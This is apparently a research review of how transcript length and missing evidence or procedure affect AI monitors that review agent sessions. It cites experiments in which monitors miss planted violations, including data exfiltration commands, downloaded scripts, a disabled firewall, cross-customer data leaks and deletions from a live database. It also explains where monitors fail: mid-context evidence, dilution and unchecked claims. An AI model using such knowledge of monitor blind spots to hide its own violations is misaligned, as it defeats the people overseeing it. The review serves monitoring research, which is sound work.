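The honest prover's guarantee holds only if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and knows a stable way to split the question. If every split she knows is unstable, she can lose even though she is right. The number of subclaims must stay small because the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The limit on a dishonest prover's reward is an average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a false answer on some. The researchers have since corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

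*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that covers each question individually. Alice loses at once if her split is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. He catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−*d*), so the number of debates needed grows roughly as ρ^*d*. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it has access only to human judgments and not to how people reach them.

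The table applies this formula to three trees with about a million claims at the bottom.

| Claim | Levels | Claims at the bottom | ρ at each level | ρ^*d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of 99 sources support the claim, and two-thirds do, at every level | 3 | 970,299 | about 4 | about 64 |
| Every passage in the record is harmless | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| One particular passage contains a violation | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 |

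The middle row is discouraging for transcript review because the debaters would need about as many checks as there are passages to establish that a record contains no violation. A single bad passage would make that claim false. Proving a violation takes few checks, since a debater who has found it can point the judge to it. Dividing the record therefore saves the most work when someone already knows where to look, or when a violation leaves traces in many places.

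### What to expect if the view is right

If dividing the record works, recall should depend on the size of each piece and the quality of the division, and only a little on the total length. A tester could keep the pieces at 20,000 tokens and lengthen the transcripts from 100,000 tokens to two million. Recall should stay nearly the same, provided the readers flag the same share of harmless transcripts at each length. If the tester instead keeps the transcripts at two million tokens and enlarges the pieces, recall should fall once the pieces exceed the readers' effective context length.

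Even with the same pieces and models, the company should catch the three purchases if it asks readers for amounts, but miss them if it asks only about broken rules.

Total length would still have some effect. If a debater picks the correct half 99% of the time, they reach the right passage in 90% of debates over 1,000 passages and 82% of debates over a million. False alarms would increase faster when separate readers score the pieces. If each reader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces, a transcript of five pieces has about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and one of 130 pieces has about a 12% chance. To keep the false positive rate at 2%, the company would have to raise the threshold on long transcripts, and it would then miss some violations with weak evidence. If recall fell much more than this while the pieces stayed the same size, that would count against the view.

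## The case that length is not the main problem

Some people think length is a secondary problem. They would say that reading the whole record and dividing it both get more out of the text, but the text may not contain the answer. Monitors also make mistakes about things that are plainly in the text, because they read without checking.

Suppose that in the database session, a colleague had pointed the name "test" to the live database a week before the agent started. The agent runs its clean-up script on "test" and the script reports success. The transcript could be identical if "test" were a real test database. Neither one reader with the whole transcript nor ten readers with a piece each would have a basis for flagging it, but someone who counted the rows in the live database would see the problem immediately.

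*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that gather their own evidence, notes that the text a judge receives can leave out files, database records and the results of running code. *How Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) therefore gives its judge of AI research projects a command line. The judge can find some errors, such as a wrong unit or test data that leaked into the training data, only by recomputing a number from the agent's code.

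Adding readers to a debate doesn't give them a source they are all missing. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat check whether a text supported a claim, read one another's arguments and decide again. The copies could point out details to one another, but they all had the same text, and their second-round arguments were usually similar to their first-round ones. When Ji tried different instructions for the three roles, the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong under every version.

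### A limit that applies to every reader

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measures how much of this problem is unavoidable for any reader. It considers an online assistant that serves many customers at once. A customer asks for a personal detail, such as their delivery address, and the assistant gives one. A monitor then reads the session and approves or blocks it. The session is harmful if the detail came from another customer's data.

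Xu prepared 40 kinds of detail, each with four equally plausible values. For each session, a program draws two different values and randomly assigns one to the customer and the other to someone else. A harmless session shows the customer's own value, and a harmful one shows the other person's. Because the assignment is random, each value is as likely to appear in a harmful session as in a harmless one.

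Let *P*₀ be the distribution of harmless transcripts, *P*₁ the distribution of harmful ones and *A* the set of transcripts that a monitor approves. If the two kinds are equally common, the monitor is right with probability

½ *P*₀(*A*) + ½ [1 − *P*₁(*A*)] = ½ + ½ [*P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*)].

The total variation distance between the two distributions, TV, is the largest value that *P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*) can take for any set *A*. Therefore

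accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

A monitor reaches this limit if it approves exactly the transcripts that are more likely to come from a harmless session than a harmful one. Randomness doesn't help, since a monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of deterministic monitors. Real violations are rare, so Xu reports balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless sessions that the monitor approves. The same limit applies to balanced accuracy however rare violations are.

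TV is 0 when harmless and harmful transcripts have the same distribution, and no reader can then beat a coin toss. It is 1 when no transcript could come from both kinds of session, which makes a perfect score possible. Suppose 40% of leaks show the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type where the customer asked for an address, and the other 60% look just like harmless sessions. TV is then 0.4, and the best monitor approves every harmless session and catches 40% of the leaks, for a balanced accuracy of 70%.

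The formula doesn't include the transcript's length. Adding a thousand steps unrelated to whether there was a leak leaves TV unchanged. If the added steps include a log of whose record the server opened, TV rises. Extra text can never lower TV, because the best monitor could ignore the addition. So if a monitor does worse on a long transcript than on a short one with the same evidence, the cause is the monitor, not the limit.

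### A second run and a rule

A monitor can detect this sort of leak by comparing the session with a second run of the same request, with different data in the other customer's account. If the assistant's answer changes, it depended on data it should not have used. Xu tested monitors with and without this second run, and with and without a rule for using it. The rule was to block the session if the stated value differed between the runs and approve it otherwise. The table gives average balanced accuracy.

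| What the monitor had | Single-turn sessions | 16-turn sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The session alone | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| The session and the rule, with instructions to imagine the second run | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| The session and a real second run, without the rule | 65.8% | 55.9% |
| The session, a real second run and the rule | 90.0% | 86.3% |

It didn't help the monitors to imagine the second run, because they mostly repeated the value they had just read. Their imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, while a random guess among the four values would have matched 25% of the time. Xu let them answer "cannot verify", but they did so in only 12.6% of cases, even though they couldn't know. Otherwise, some monitors approved nearly everything and others blocked most sessions. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless sessions.

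Giving monitors the evidence was not enough either. Xu gave six monitors the customer's true value from the company's records, so they only had to compare two strings. They averaged 68.2% without the rule and 100% with it.

Another test used obvious leaks. The assistant answered with the wrong kind of value every time, so TV was 1, and a 20-line program scored 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the request. Among the seven models tested on both versions, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The instruction made no difference where TV was 0, as the limit requires.

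This result is better evidence that length is secondary than the tests with TV = 0 are. The whole exchange was two lines long and contained the evidence, yet the monitors missed most of what a simple program caught. Xu concludes that they mainly lacked a procedure, not capability. That may be less true of newer models, since the nine tested ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and a stronger model might check the kind of value without being told. Xu found no link between capability and performance, but a test of nine models could detect only a strong link.

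Even when the TV is 1, a realistic monitor may be unable to succeed. In a control test, one value from the pool always indicated a leak, but identifying it required knowledge of how the program generated the sessions. The models scored 49.8%. A company's monitor is in the same position when it has no information about which email addresses the company has approved, and changing the transcript's length wouldn't provide that information.

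Second runs are a limited remedy. Comparing only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the entire reply caught 90.4% of those other leaks, but it also flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions, because the assistant's wording varied from run to run. Xu also tested the method on sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user's stated opinion. With a second run and the rule, monitors averaged 83.9%, with individual scores from 50% to 100%. Repeating a day-long coding session would also be much more expensive than repeating one question.

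### Two monitors that collapsed

For the longer sessions, Xu placed the same exchange in the middle of an agent's tool calls and results, and varied the length from 2 to 64 turns. Monitors that saw only the session stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%, as the limit predicts. This isn't evidence that length is harmless, because a monitor that is already guessing can't get much worse.

The more informative test gave monitors both the second run and the rule. Five of the seven held steady or improved by up to 9 points as the sessions grew longer. The other two, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points. Both were nearly perfect on short sessions, with no sign that they would do barely better than chance on long ones.

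For those two monitors, length was the main problem. They had the evidence and the procedure, and they used both successfully on short sessions. A company that tested them only on short sessions could have chosen either one. The average over all seven monitors declined smoothly and would have hidden their collapse. Sixty-four turns is also short compared with the 554 tool calls the main agent made in the 13-million-token research run. The test sessions were synthetic, so it is hard to tell how many monitors would collapse on real ones.

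### Rules that judges read but don't apply

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. The reasoning can help only if it carries information about the violation that the prompt does not, and even then the monitor may fail to use it. The monitor may infer the wrong action from the reasoning, or it may infer the right one and still misjudge whether it is a violation. They expect the second error to be the larger problem with current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning.

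An experiment with ordinary office tasks shows that a judge can have a rule and not apply it. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules against actions such as emailing someone the task hadn't authorized or closing a support ticket before solving the problem. A program compared the agents' tool calls with the rules and found 27 violations. A Gemini 3 Flash judge, which had the full transcript and the program's source code, missed 12 of them. Human reviewers who didn't know the program's or the judge's decisions agreed that all 12 were violations.

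Ye and colleagues then gave the judge the complete service logs too. It missed the same 12 violations, so a lack of information did not cause those misses. It also raised two false alarms in 50 clean runs. When runs from nine more agents were included, the judge with only the transcript and code missed 37 of 96 violations.

This comparison favors the program, because the list of violations contains only those the program found. It also leaves out harmful actions for which nobody had written a rule. Ye and colleagues partly blame the long context, but they did not test the judge at different lengths. The runs were not especially long for coding agents. In the main setting, GPT-5.4's context peaked at about 49,000 tokens and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at about 32,000.

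Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested judges on multi-turn transcripts of agents that had received harmful requests. The researchers, who work at RAND, edited 16 transcripts so that they broke the grading criteria and another 16 so that they met them. People reviewed the edits and changed at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations. The errors went in different directions:

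| Judge | Violations missed, of 16 | Acceptable transcripts flagged, of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 (31%) | 1 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 (13%) | 4 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | 2 (13%) | 1 (6%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 (13%) | 1 (6%) |

The best combination of three judges did no better than GPT-4o alone. With 16 transcripts per test, the differences between judges could easily be due to chance. Dev and colleagues also didn't vary transcript length, so their results show that judges make mistakes on transcripts of this kind, but not whether they would make fewer on shorter ones.

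Some types of mistake are also harder for judges than others. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that several leading models had less trouble with structural errors in tool use than with claims that the evidence didn't support. The best overall scores were 45.7% for judging an agent's reasoning, 54.5% for its tool use and 47.5% for its final report. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Lei studied ordering conversations of five to nine turns and found that a judge can notice a defect but have no category for it. Elasky and colleagues saw debate judges restate a debater's claims instead of verifying them.

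### A checklist for code audits

*How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (July 2026) is a case study that is closer to the work of an overseer because its agent audits code. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.4 mini, followed written instructions, and the researchers applied 24 checks to the finished work. With about 11,000 characters of context, 8 of 10 runs passed. With about 299,000 characters, or roughly 75,000 tokens, 3 of 10 passed, whether or not the added material was relevant. If length had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about 7% of the time.

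The agents still covered more than 92% of the requirements in the long contexts, but a few omissions were enough to fail a run. If an agent meets each of 24 requirements independently 99% of the time, it meets all of them in 79% of runs. If it meets each one 95% of the time, that falls to 29%. A small loss of reliability on each requirement could therefore account for the whole decline.

The agent passed every run of a second task in both short and long contexts, so the study doesn't support a universal length at which agents begin to fail. The agent also passed 10 of 10 runs with a detailed external checklist, against 5 of 10 with a generic instruction to check itself. That 50-point difference is as large as the one between short and long contexts. The first task is still evidence that length matters, since irrelevant text did as much damage as relevant text.

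### Steps and tokens

A longer transcript usually contains more steps as well as more tokens, and the extra steps could be causing the failures. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *r*, and any error ruins the result, it completes all *H* steps correctly with probability *r*^*H*. At 99% per step, the agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly, even if it remembers everything it has read.

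Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two causes. The experiment concerns agents that carry out tasks, not overseers that read about them. In one task, for example, the agent keeps track of several account balances through a series of operations. Mittal gave nine models the same operations in three ways and measured how the odds of success changed each time the number of operations doubled:

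- With one instruction per turn and the full history, the odds fell by about 36%.
- With one instruction per turn and a shortened history, they fell by about 50%.
- With all the instructions in a single turn, they fell by about 33%.

An agent that succeeded 80% of the time would drop to about 72% after one doubling with the full history and 67% with the shortened one. Because shortening the context made the drop larger, Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps and not by the length of the context.

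The results don't fully support that conclusion. Shortening the history also removed earlier work that the agent might have needed, which could hide any benefit of a shorter input. In the other two versions, the text grew with the number of operations. A cleaner test would keep the number of operations at 16 and add unrelated text. The results do show that cutting an agent's history can be harmful, as with the lost summaries in *T1*.

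Some monitoring resembles the balance task. A monitor that has to know what "test" refers to must follow every change to the settings file. If it handles each change correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it will be right after 69 changes only about half the time. Detecting a local violation doesn't require following a chain of changes, so the number of steps should matter much less.

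### Comparing the two effects

If missing evidence and missing procedures are the main problem, supplying them should raise recall far more than shortening the transcript. A tester could run the same monitor on transcripts of 5,000 and 500,000 tokens, with and without a specific checklist, holding the false positive rate at 2%. The checklist should help about as much on long transcripts as on short ones, and little of the difference between the two lengths should remain once the monitor has it.

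Xu's averages fit this fairly well. Among monitors that were also run with the rule, it added 24 points on single-turn sessions and 30 points on 16-turn sessions. Going from one turn to 16 lowered the average by 10 points without the rule and 4 points with it. Mistral Small and Qwen do not fit, because they declined sharply even when they had all the information they needed. If most monitors behaved like those two at 500,000 tokens, a better checklist would not be enough.

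## Whether longer inputs by themselves make models miss information

Mistral Small and Qwen, the two monitors whose performance collapsed on Xu's longer sessions, are transformers, like almost all current language models. The way transformers process text gives some reason to expect such failures, but their severity depends heavily on the task.

### How attention spreads over a long input

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, every token collects information from the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention. The model gives each of those tokens a score *z*, which is high if the token seems relevant, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. As Wu, Wang and colleagues write in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

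*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*z*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ᵢₖ).

The sum covers every token that *i* can attend to. The weights therefore add up to 1, and each token's weight depends on all the others.

Suppose a monitor is about to judge the database session, and the one token that matters is the name of the database in the delete command. It has a score of 10, and the *n* other tokens each have a score of 0. Because exp(0) = 1, the relevant token gets a weight of

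*e*¹⁰ / (*e*¹⁰ + *n*).

*e*¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the relevant token's weight is 0.96 when *n* is 1,000, 0.18 when *n* is 100,000 and 0.02 when *n* is a million. In this effect, called dilution, each irrelevant token gets only a tiny weight, but a million of them together get 98%.

Real models can do much better than this. The example has a single attention head, and so one set of scores, while real models have many heads in each layer. Only one head has to pick out the relevant token, and later layers can pass on that token's information. Scores can also be negative. If the irrelevant tokens score −5 instead of 0, the relevant one keeps a weight of 0.77 among a million. A model that reasons in writing can also copy the delete command into its notes, which puts it at the end of the input, and work from that copy.

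The example is also too optimistic in assuming that nothing else looks relevant. If there are only 1,000 other tokens, but ten of them are near matches that score 9, the weight of the relevant token falls to 0.21, almost as low as with 100,000 unrelated tokens. A coding session in which the agent repeatedly clears out test databases has many near matches for the one deletion that matters.

### Why the position of a token matters

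In this example, it makes no difference where the relevant token is. In a real transformer it can, for at least three reasons.

Causal masking lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can attend to the first one, so the first token's content reaches the end of the input both directly and through all the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues prove that in an attention-only network, influence concentrates on the first token as the number of layers grows.

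Real transformers also have residual connections, which preserve the content of the last tokens by adding what a layer collects to what each token already contained. Suppose an input has three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among the tokens it can read. The model predicts the next token from the final state of the last one. The table shows the combined effect as each token's contribution to that state.

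| Network | First token | Middle token | Last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, with each token keeping half of its previous content | 32% | 24% | 44% |

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) shows mathematically that tokens in the middle of an input influence the output less than those near the start or end, whatever the input's length. Chowdhury also finds this U-shaped pattern in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, and its broad shape remained after ordinary training. The study measured how strongly each token influences the output, not whether the model can retrieve it, and Chowdhury does not claim that training can never overcome the bias.

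The second reason is position encoding, which gives the model the order of the tokens. One type subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score for every token of distance. If that amount is 0.01, a token 1,000 places back loses 10 points, which would be its whole advantage in the dilution example. Rotary encoding, also popular, changes the scores by rotating the vectors used to compute them, and Wu and colleagues find that it favors nearby text less strongly. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine masking, residual connections and position encoding in one theory in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, its predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence of each token than those of a theory with attention alone. They don't claim that every transformer must have a U-shape.

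The third explanation is training data. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on examples whose answers were always at the beginning or the end, the networks did worst in the middle, but this dip did not appear when the answers were spread evenly. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the U-shape to training on a mix of tasks, some that require information from far back and others that depend mostly on recent text.

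If training contributes to the bias, more training might reduce it. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows Hunyuan-A13B through additional training on long inputs. At first, the model had particular trouble with facts 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but this eased considerably as training continued. This supports the view that long-context failures are a training problem.

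The theories don't explain everything. Wu and colleagues found that adding layers strengthened the preference for early text. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, studied four trained models as they predicted the next word from the previous ten, and found that deeper layers relied more on the most recent words. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the text. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the tasks and measurements differed, but it would be risky to predict from a monitor's architecture alone which information it will miss.

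### From lost in the middle to lost at the beginning

Researchers had seen the U-shape in models' answers before they had these explanations. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models were most accurate when the document came first or last and less accurate when it was in the middle. This became known as the lost-in-the-middle effect. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), the effect appeared in GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and two open models, and it also appeared when models had to look up a value in a long list.

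Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, asked whether the models had failed to notice the right document or had noticed it and used another. They repeated the setup with 20 documents and a small open model, Vicuna 7B. Documents at both ends got more attention even after the researchers shuffled them. The model still gave a document more attention when it was relevant, so they treated attention as a sum:

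attention to a document at position *k* = relevance + bias(*k*) + noise.

To estimate a model's bias toward the start and end of its input, researchers put the same dummy document in each position and measured how much attention it got. Subtracting this amount from the attention a real document gets in the same position leaves an estimate of the real document's relevance. When the right document was in the middle, ranking by raw attention put it in the top three 21% of the time, and ranking by corrected attention did so 68% of the time. So the model often had the information it needed to identify the document, but the bias obscured that information. Using the corrected attention to generate answers improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

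Also in 2024, another group released RULER, a benchmark that tests more than finding one passage, with tasks such as keeping track of variables. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) review benchmarks of this kind in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* and note that models that do well on simple retrieval don't always do well on more complex tasks.

By 2025, the evidence on the lost-in-the-middle effect was inconsistent, and some researchers could not find it. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that Liu's group had used inputs of up to 6,000 tokens, while one study that found no effect had used about 100,000. They suspected that the effect depends on how much of the context window the input fills.

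The study tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each of the 400 test items had a short passage placed at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. The full input filled between 6% and 100% of the window. Each item had a retrieval question and a reasoning question, both true-or-false. For example, a passage might state that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the passage states directly. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining both statements.

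With *F*, *M* and *L* for accuracy when the passage is first, in the middle or last, they measured

- the preference for early text as *F* − *M*,
- the preference for late text as *L* − *M*, and
- the lost-in-the-middle effect as the sum of the two if both are positive, and 0 otherwise.

The effect was strong in inputs that filled up to half of the window, peaking at about 25% of the window for reasoning and 38% for retrieval. It declined sharply beyond 50% because accuracy for passages at the beginning dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. For example, a model that scores 90% at the beginning, 70% in the middle and 85% at the end has an effect of 35 points. If its score at the beginning falls to 65%, the effect is 0, although the model has only become worse. In nearly full windows, the models generally did better the closer the passage was to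 the end.

This would be awkward for a monitor, because the user's instruction not to change the production database is in the first message. A session of 600,000 tokens fills 60% of a one-million-token window. If the same pattern holds at that scale, which Veseli and colleagues did not test, the instruction is in one of the places where the monitor is most likely to miss it. The company can easily repeat the first message at the end of the monitor's input, but it can't do that for the delete command because it doesn't know where the command is.

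The halfway point may also vary between models. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shape in shorter inputs could come from training mostly on short texts, so the change might occur at a different point in a model trained on more long texts.

Depending on the model, accuracy on the reasoning questions was 72% to 82% when the model got the matching retrieval question right, and 35% to 52%, about what guessing would achieve, when it got that question wrong. The passage's position made much less difference after successful retrieval, so positional bias in reasoning seems to come mostly from failing to find the passage. The retrieval question is an imperfect test of whether a model found the passage, because a model can get a true-or-false question right by luck.

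### What happens when the model has found the evidence

Longer inputs may make models less accurate even when they can find the evidence. Du and colleagues put all the evidence for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with filler in between. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With inputs extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

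The filler in that test was a collection of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore replaced it with blank space, and performance still fell. They then blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the evidence and the question differed from the short version, and found a similar drop. The model probably handles distant information differently. Dilution can't explain this result, because the blocked tokens get no weight.

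Larger models generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini gained 6 points on mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 6 points on mathematics but 68 on the multiple-choice questions. These models are all old, and the results are too uneven to support a general rule about how much accuracy falls at a given length. They do show that being able to quote a line is weak evidence that a model will use it correctly.

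Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model first recite the relevant evidence and then answer from this shorter text, which improved GPT-4o's results on RULER by up to 4%. A monitor prompt that requires quotations from the transcript, like the one in *Back to Basics*, may help for the same reason.

### Eighteen models with the difficulty held constant

To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hong and colleagues at Chroma kept the question and the sentence that answers it fixed and changed only the amount of surrounding text. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight lengths and with the answer in 11 positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew. The position of the answer made no notable difference in this test, so a model can get worse on long inputs even when it finds information in the middle about as well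 as information at the start or end.

Hong and colleagues found that as the input grew, accuracy fell faster for answers that least resembled the question than for close matches. They wrote eight answers to each question, some much more similar to it than others. In short inputs, the better models could match even the least similar answers to the question.

They also added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor was about advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to say that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A monitor that did either could miss a violation.

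All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when they left them in a logical order, which is hard to explain. If this also applies to transcripts, a test that pads a session with random material could overestimate how well a monitor reads real sessions, which have a logical order.

In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about earlier conversations with a user, given either the full history, which averaged 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, which averaged 300. Every model family did much better with the short version, though letting the models reason first narrowed the gap. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, replied that the full history didn't give the dates of two events when it did. This comparison doesn't isolate length, because the full history also contains distractors and the model has to find the relevant parts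 itself. A monitor faces the same combination, which makes the result more relevant to oversight. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models do better with less text, but it published its code so that others could repeat the tests.

### Long searches that end too early

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied context rot in the text that agents accumulate as they work. They tested four open models that searched the web or a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions. On the BrowseComp test, Qwen3.5 answered 35% of the questions correctly. In another 53% of runs, it gave up or gave a wrong answer but said it was unsure. Such failures became more common as the searches grew longer, well before the 256,000-token context window was full.

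Hard questions lead to long searches, so difficulty could partly explain this. But models also gave up on questions that they answered correctly in most of their other runs. Xia and colleagues had another model label each step of a search by whether the agent was struggling. Agents were generally more likely to give up in searches with more failed attempts than in others of similar length, and in longer searches than in others with a similar share of failed attempts. Both length and past failures therefore seem to matter, although the comparison can't fully rule out differences in difficulty.

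Telling Qwen3.5 to continue searching lowered the share of runs in which it gave up only from 53.4% to 53.0%. Having it summarize its history whenever the text reached 32,000 tokens lowered that share to 2.4% and raised accuracy from 35% to 47%. However, 38% of runs then ended without any answer, so many runs in which it would have given up ran out of turns or context instead.

Most monitors read a transcript without searching it. But if a company lets its monitor search a 13-million-token record, the monitor could stop after several failed searches and report that it found nothing.

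### Steady averages and changing answers

Irrelevant text can change how well a newer model answers individual questions while barely changing its overall accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. Its performance on individual questions changed more, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

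For each question *i*, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. Zhang and colleagues define instability as the average size of this change, whichever way it goes:

instability = (1/*N*) Σ |Δᵢ|.

Suppose that out of 100 questions, five improve by 40 points, five get worse by 40 points and the rest stay the same. Average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 4 points, and the worst-affected tenth of the questions lose 20 points on average.

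The real results were similar. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points overall and by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. On a science test, Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 3 points overall and by 53.2 on the worst-affected tenth. Models can answer the same question differently each time, and selecting the worst tenth exaggerates that randomness. The researchers therefore asked each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it, then subtracted the change they would expect from chance.

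Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect. For GPT-5.4, the losses in the worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, but for GPT-5.5 they leveled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. GPT-5.4's changes with ten added tokens had almost no correlation with its changes at 10,000. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step through the general-knowledge questions, the loss in its worst tenth fell from 19.7 points to 6.4.

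If monitors behave like this, a company could measure 90% recall on both short and long transcripts while the monitor misses different violations in each. The company would detect this only if it planted the same violations in transcripts of several lengths and compared the results case by case. A second monitor might catch some of what the first one misses, because the affected questions overlapped little between models. Benchmark questions are very different from transcripts, though, and two monitors could still miss some of the same violations for other reasons.

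### Why finding a fact says little about oversight

These experiments test different abilities. The table compares three of them with what a monitor would have to do in the database session and in the variation where "test" points to the live database.

| Ability | Question in an experiment | Question for a monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieving a stated fact | Is Julie younger than Julian, when the text says so? | Does the transcript contain a command that deletes rows from "production"? |
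| Matching by meaning | Who has been to Helsinki, when the text says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum? | Did the agent change anything the user wanted left alone? |
| Combining facts | Is Samantha younger than Julian, when the text compares each of them with Julie? | Did the clean-up script run on the live database? |

The Helsinki question comes from NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark. The question and the text share no useful words, so a model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki to answer correctly. In describing the benchmark, Hong and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on questions like this than on ordinary retrieval tests.

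A text search could answer the retrieval question in the table almost as well as a model that does well on it, so a company that knew the exact command to look for wouldn't need a monitor to find it. Usually the company knows only the general rule, and the monitor has to recognize which of several thousand ordinary commands breaks it. If a violation is spread across two steps, a monitor that finds each step 90% of the time, independently of the other, finds both 81% of the time and still has to reason about them.

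Retrieval tests also specify what the model should look for, and the input normally contains it. A monitor has to find violations without being told what to look for, and most of the transcripts it reads contain none. So even a high retrieval score at close to a million tokens, like the one OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, is weak evidence about what share of violations a monitor would catch.

A monitor sometimes has to establish that something didn't happen. If a user allows changes only with permission, for example, the monitor may need to establish that the agent never asked for it, and no single line of the transcript shows that. Hong and colleagues point to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test of whether models notice that a piece of text is missing, and report that performance on it also falls as the input grows.

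## Whether monitors miss more in longer agent transcripts

In May 2026, Martin and Roger measured how transcript length affects whether monitors notice violations that nobody has pointed out. They took violations that monitors usually caught in short transcripts, surrounded them with harmless work and counted how many the monitors still caught. Because the violations stayed the same, any extra misses had to come from the added text.

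### The same violation in a longer transcript

Martin and Roger built two test sets. For the first, they took a harmless transcript from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and attached a dangerous command to one of the agent's ordinary commands. The added command was an obvious local violation that either sent the user's data to an outside server or downloaded and ran a script. The second set used MonitorBench transcripts with a subtler danger, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. Martin and Roger placed harmless Claude Code transcripts either before the MonitorBench transcript or both before and after it.

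The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt similar to one Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. Each answer had to begin with "true" or "false", so a monitor could reason only in its hidden thinking. The researchers adjusted the prompt for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts.

When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the firewall transcript, the three models missed the violation 2 to 30 times as often as they did without the added text. These multiples are hard to interpret without the original miss rates. A 30-fold rise is possible only if the monitor missed at most 3.3% of the violations in short transcripts. Going from 1% missed to 30% is a 30-fold rise that lowers recall by 29 points, while going from 20% to 40% is a twofold rise that lowers it by 20. For the company with 20 violations in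 10,000 sessions, a monitor with 90% recall misses two. It would miss four if long transcripts doubled its miss rate, and all 20 if they raised it tenfold.

The obvious commands also became harder to catch. None of the three monitors found all of them in the long transcripts.

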